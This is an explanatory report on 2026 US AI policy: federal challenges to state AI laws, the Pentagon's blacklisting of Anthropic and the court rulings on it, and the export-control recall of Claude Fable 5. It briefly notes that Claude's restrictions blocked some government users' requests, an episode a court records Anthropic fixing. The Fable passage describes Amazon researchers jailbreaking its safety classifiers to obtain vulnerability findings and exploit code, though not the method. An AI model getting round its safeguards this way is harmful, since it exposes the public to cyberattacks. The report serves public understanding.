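Commerce missed its 11 March 2026 deadline to publish the list. It still had not done so in May, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay held up both the broadband penalty, which depends on the list, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline, which runs from the list's publication. In June, ABC News found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state. The administration did release its legislative framework on 20 March, asking Congress for a national standard.

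The first lawsuit came from a company, xAI, which sued Colorado on 9 April over its 2024 law requiring companies to manage the risk of discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that preventing unequal outcomes would in practice force companies to take race, sex and religion into account, which the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the department's intervention as the administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI.

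A magistrate judge then paused enforcement, but Colorado's attorney general, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly requested this because the legislature might change the law, so the pause was not a victory for the federal argument. The legislature passed a narrower replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system is used in an important decision about them, and explain any unfavourable decision. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the rewriting partly to federal pressure. Colorado had already delayed the law after complaints from industry, so the lawsuit may only have sped up a retreat that was under way. The case remains open, and xAI has 28 days to seek an injunction once Colorado finishes the rules for the new law.

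On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to propose its policy statement. The FTC argues that a state law forcing a model to alter a true answer makes the model's developer deceive customers, which federal law prohibits. The proposal centres on the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A policy statement only sets out how an agency reads a statute, so a court would be free to disagree.

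The Justice Department next became involved in a dispute over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which generate sexual images of real people. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated free speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law in its 18 August filing. But the department argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The filing is in some tension with the White House's promise to leave consumer protection alone.

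On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban. xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue, and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. So the ruling helps Minnesota but does little to settle how far states may regulate AI. The company appealed the same day.

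Neither case involves a law on frontier developers. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

### The argument over a patchwork

In his order, Trump complains of "50 discordant" state standards, which he says are especially hard on start-ups. The complaint is much weaker for frontier laws than for hiring rules, which may differ widely for a company that screens job applicants in every state. The heavier duties in California's and New York's frontier laws apply only to large companies, which can afford to file reports in several states. The laws also overlap heavily because legislators copied one another. They can still diverge, as with Illinois's audit requirement, and an incident might be reportable in one state but not in another.

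A better argument is that one state's laws can affect people who had no vote on them. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it is likely to adopt the strictest state's precautions everywhere, and Texans end up living with decisions made in California. The order calls this an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though its costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. Requiring a developer to publish a safety plan interferes less with business elsewhere than regulating how a product is built.

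The administration also argues that the United States cannot risk slowing down while it is racing China, but the administration has not shown that disclosure laws slow developers down. American developers released a series of stronger models in 2026 while SB 53 was in force.

The states reply that Congress has had years to write a national standard and has not done so, and that preemption without a federal replacement would leave the largest developers with fewer duties rather than simpler ones. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 argued that states must be free to use their existing laws against the dangers of AI and to try new approaches, especially to protect children. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored SB 315, dismissed the president's threats. "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois," she told the Associated Press, "but we’re pretty independent."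 State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group whose members include technology companies. Many of the new bills are narrower than earlier attempts, partly because governors in both parties had resisted broad ones.

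## 2026: the Pentagon and Anthropic dispute terms of use

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the company's terms for military customers, which ruled out two uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, and when the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

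American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to build Claude into its work. Neither side contests this history. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set it out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her main ruling in one of the two cases that followed.

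Anthropic's military terms were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from early December until 4 March.

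Amodei objected to the weapons use on technical grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. He also objected to the surveillance use on legal grounds, arguing that AI lets a government use information about Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect them enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

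On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Six days earlier, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's part in that operation. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad as a reason for distrust. By then Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

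Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

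### The blacklisting

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". That wording would have forced Amazon, which sells computing to both the military and Anthropic, to choose between them.

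Several agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask what the measures meant for them.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It is a procurement finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into supplier contracts.

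The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown because the company had demanded a say in operations and was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

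### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). OpenAI said the contract allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The contract's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons refer largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would keep control of the technical safeguards around its models.

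Anthropic's exclusions would have applied even to legal uses. Limits that follow the law and Pentagon policy can loosen when the government changes or reinterprets either. In a staff memo that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". But safeguards run by the supplier can block a request, which Anthropic's clauses could not do. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it may have more practical power over what its models do for the military than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's complaint about vetoes.

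Hegseth's January order makes the "any lawful use" clause a condition for every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

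### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of the code on the armed forces, because it feared that foreign suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military computers. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for intelligence, command or weapons if there is a risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones the department considered. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law in the federal trial court in San Francisco, where Lin sits.

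The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar definition, but it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of dangerous acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Challenges under this law must be filed directly with the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

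On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace".

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. After that, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon and its contractors could not use Claude in military work, but other agencies could still buy it and contractors could use it in other work.

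The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The only outside brief it lists for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

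### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the case without a trial, finding that the important facts were not in dispute. To prove illegal retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

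The best evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its statements to the press. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the two exclusions had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work.

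That answer is weaker than the evidence about motive. The Pentagon had changed its policy in January, so a restriction it once tolerated had become a reason to reject a supplier. Lin had a better reply, because the government had stated in its own filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the government's real fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting Hegseth's clause.

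Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to sabotage anything. The government had also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, in a second statement, he discussed only the risk from updates. By then Anthropic had explained that it cannot reach, change or shut down a copy of Claude installed on the Pentagon's systems. The developer of a closed model can usually cut a customer off, but the Pentagon had its own installation. Each new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies have tested it.

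The remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. In July the Justice Department argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them like hardware, Huamani reported. The difficulty is real, since Lin concluded that testing was adequate because the government offered no contrary evidence, and nobody proved that the tests would catch a carefully hidden flaw. But it applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining objection was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

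Lin held that lost trust did not satisfy section 3252, which she read as covering hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found procedural faults. According to her order, Hegseth wrote that nothing less intrusive would work, but the record contains no discussion of any alternative. The Pentagon's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided this one. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

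Lin's third main ground was due process. In an emergency, the government can act against a company before hearing its objections, but she found no emergency. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's belief that the company controlled installed copies of Claude.

Lin rejected one broad claim, holding that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded the president's powers by telling all agencies to stop using its products. She faulted Trump's order for its retaliatory purpose and the lack of notice, so her ruling leaves open whether a president could order the same thing for a legitimate reason. The final order permanently blocks the government's measures but does not require anyone to buy Claude, so the Pentagon can still choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

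### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. President Trump appointed both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of "manipulate" (to skilfully arrange, operate or control) and "deny" (to decline to grant or allow), neither of which implies a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

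Anthropic told the appeals court, too, that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority considered this irrelevant because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin described only one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. It involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

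Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he saw no causal link between Anthropic's protected advocacy and the designation. In his view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department "deemed essential". The court had already called that refusal the impetus for the designation in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

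The majority held that the Pentagon could act before giving Anthropic a hearing because speed was needed. It found any breach of the statute's notice rules harmless, because the Pentagon had since sent Anthropic its evidence, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of taking milder measures and examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It said that weighing the dangers of a new technology was a matter for the president and the defence secretary.

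Henderson read the same list of verbs differently. Because "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she argued that it too means subversive and deceptive conduct. She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

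Henderson observed that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon thinks unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product, and so poses more than a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to force contract terms on suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, but the definitions support its worry. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any developer could be a supply-chain risk if a secretary objected to the refusals.

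### What remains in force

| Measure | Claimed legal basis | Result in court | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | None stated | Lin found it retaliatory | A permanent injunction stops agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin found it unlawful | Not in force |
| Designation under section 3252 | The procurement law on adversaries | Lin found it unlawful | Not in force |
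| Designation under the 2018 Act | The procurement law on "any person" | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force at the Pentagon and in its contractors' military work |

Despite its alarm in March, the Pentagon was still preparing in September, about six months after the removal order, to move the last of its classified AI work from Claude to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other parts of the government moved closer to Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency reportedly began to use.

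Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal against her August ruling too.

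### Whether both rulings can be right

Under the statutes, a company may fail to qualify as an adversary that subverts a system and still be a person who manipulates a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But in practice, a secretary who can't meet the narrower definition can now use the broader one.

The findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. They may differ because the courts judged different acts. Lin considered the whole campaign, including an order to agencies with no military role and a ban on unrelated private business. A dispute over a contract clause explains neither of these measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from military supply. Perhaps the Pentagon dropped Claude because of the clause, and the government added the other measures because of the criticism.

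But Lin also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memorandum. If Anthropic's speech was a decisive reason for one, it is hard to believe that it played no part in the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic was designated for refusing the clause or for its public statements. In his ultimatum, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused his terms, whether or not it criticised him, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March. That suggests the clause mattered most, and that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting it. Lin inferred from the continued talks that the officials never really feared sabotage and wanted to punish Anthropic publicly before settling quietly. The memorandum supports her, since it lists Anthropic's public statements among its reasons,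 and this is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's finding that speech had no causal role. Lin's finding that the government would not have acted without the speech is also uncertain, because by late February the refusal and the publicity had become one dispute.

The courts also disagree about urgency, and Lin's position is stronger. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's product, keeping it in classified systems for that long, so it could probably have taken a week to hear from the company first.

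### A veto or a refusal to sell

The Pentagon's case is strongest on who should decide. Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and voters can remove the president, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vital supplier cannot keep control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, Anthropic's terms would have given it a veto in those cases, even if it always answered and agreed.

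Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products. The Pentagon could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still depend on the model through a contractor, so ending that dependence may require a rule for contractors. This is the best argument for an exclusion, though Michael did not make it in his memorandum. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors.

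Anthropic replies that it was refusing to sell its product for a particular use, as suppliers routinely do, and that it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. It had never tried to stop a particular operation, and nobody in either case disputed the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. The record supports Anthropic on this point. The veto argument justifies replacing a supplier, but not telling the Treasury to stop using Claude or telling a contractor to end unrelated business with the company.

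The punishment also affects what other suppliers dare to ask for. In April, a contracting industry source said companies feared that the administration would judge them on past public positions instead of their work, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon would have to forgo a use or ask Congress for help if several developers refused to allow it, but if each expects a designation for refusing, the Pentagon can set terms for the whole industry without legislation.

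Neither principle settles how AI may be used to watch Americans. Anthropic's exclusion would have protected them only while the Pentagon bought from Anthropic. Under "any lawful use", their protection depends on the surveillance laws. Congress could write either of Anthropic's exclusions into law, binding every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

The Pentagon also had a milder way to reduce a supplier's leverage, which was to use several vendors. Michael said in May that it had depended on a single AI vendor for its classified systems and would "never again" do so. With several models already installed, it could have declined Anthropic's terms and switched to another model.

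## April to August 2026: who decides whether a model is released

In April 2026, about a month after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company finished Claude Mythos, a model that much of the US government wanted. Mythos could find software flaws that nobody had noticed, even in open-source code that experts had studied for decades, and could on its own combine several into a working attack. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to sell to the public.

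Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers with similar tools found them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the programme grew. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. It then sent the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

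When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it mostly kept researchers waiting. In April 2026, the organizations without access to Mythos included banks and allied governments that might soon face attackers with equally good tools, and a private company was deciding which of them could prepare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what such attacks could do to the financial system. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) credits him with warning of the danger early, helping the White House chief of staff re-engage Anthropic, and getting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity finished. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), concern about Mythos prompted that order.

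Officials also expanded their existing testing of AI models, although the administration had spent its first year removing AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their new models before release, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### What the order of 2 June provides

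A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump postponed signing it (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The White House feared that such a long wait would hurt American companies competing with China, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), which cites the Council on Foreign Relations. Executive Order 14409 cut the period to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), called the cut a minor win for the industry and for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief AI adviser and still advised him informally. BGR found the rest of the order much the same as the drafts.

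The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that defends civilian networks. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA knows more about hacking than any regulator does, but it also has its own uses for models that are good at hacking.

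In the same 60 days the agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and choose with the government which "trusted partners" get the model early. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days end when the model is released to the other trusted partners. Many press accounts instead describe them as a wait before public release, which could come considerably later. In effect, the order turned Glasswing into a general procedure in which the government gets access first and helps choose who gets it next. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with officials while they developed the approach.

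The order does not specify what happens if the government objects to what it finds. It creates no power to delay a release, and it states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have gone further, because the order relies on no statute that would allow a permit system. But the disclaimer covers only that section. A standard clause near the end preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

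### The release and recall of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. As a margin of safety, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. US government testers and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch by attacking them.

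Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had announced the release date several times and officials had not objected.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already getting worse. After the administration approved the 111 organisations, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Axios reported that the administration threatened export controls over this in late May or early June, though a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off access when asked, without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan cite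 a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

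The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a "national security threat", and would not describe the threat. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Sacks said Amodei refused to act, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused.

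At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei to warn him that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realised that complying would mean taking the models offline, and called Lutnick back. A US official told Axios that Lutnick said this was the goal. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered users such as a bank in Paris or a student in Ohio on a visa, as well as some of Anthropic's own engineers, but not US citizens or permanent residents. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could exclude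 all foreign nationals only by excluding everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed their own nationality checks.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can currently build. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers asked the White House to lift the controls in an open letter, described in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic offered changes to its safeguards, but CAISI and the NSA rejected them as inadequate.

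Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". In April Anthropic had drawn up the list of Mythos users and consulted the government about it, but now, for the moment, the government controlled the list.

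Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick set conditions and Anthropic accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The government has not published a list of the conditions, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government.

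Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, since neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to tell a trivial one from an emergency. The proposed scale scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Lutnick gave a vaguer standard when he wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

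### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on a single company. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that such letters are familiar but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in every country.

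Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first lets Commerce control items that could serve military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This provision is an odd basis for a ban that also covered the British and the Japanese, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

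Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as exporting it to their home country. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

The rules on deemed exports fit customers badly, since customers never see the weights or the code. Commerce explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It would probably answer that customers could distill the model, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the rules leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the risk of reconstruction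 doesn't make sharing object code a release, the risk of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chat with Fable as one.

Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, that a model's answers might be controlled technology if someone needed them to build something like a restricted hacking tool. That could justify blocking some answers, but the letter barred foreigners from using the named models for any purpose. Rozenshtein nonetheless found the government's legal framework plausible on its face, whereas Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Both, however, doubt that the rules cover ordinary use over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Commerce a firmer basis for controlling the weights, but the Trump administration had abandoned it in 2025.

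Anthropic had poor options for challenging the letter. It could apply for licences, but the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, and the company was suing one of the three. Individual licences would also have been unworkable for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Commerce's rules also allowed an internal appeal, but it would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, whose boss had sent the letter.

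The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, perhaps on the ground that computer code is protected speech, and it chose to negotiate instead. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, removing the most direct opportunity for a court to decide whether using a model is an export.

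On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick with similar questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had measured all models against the same standard. Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that such letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

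### How strong the security case was

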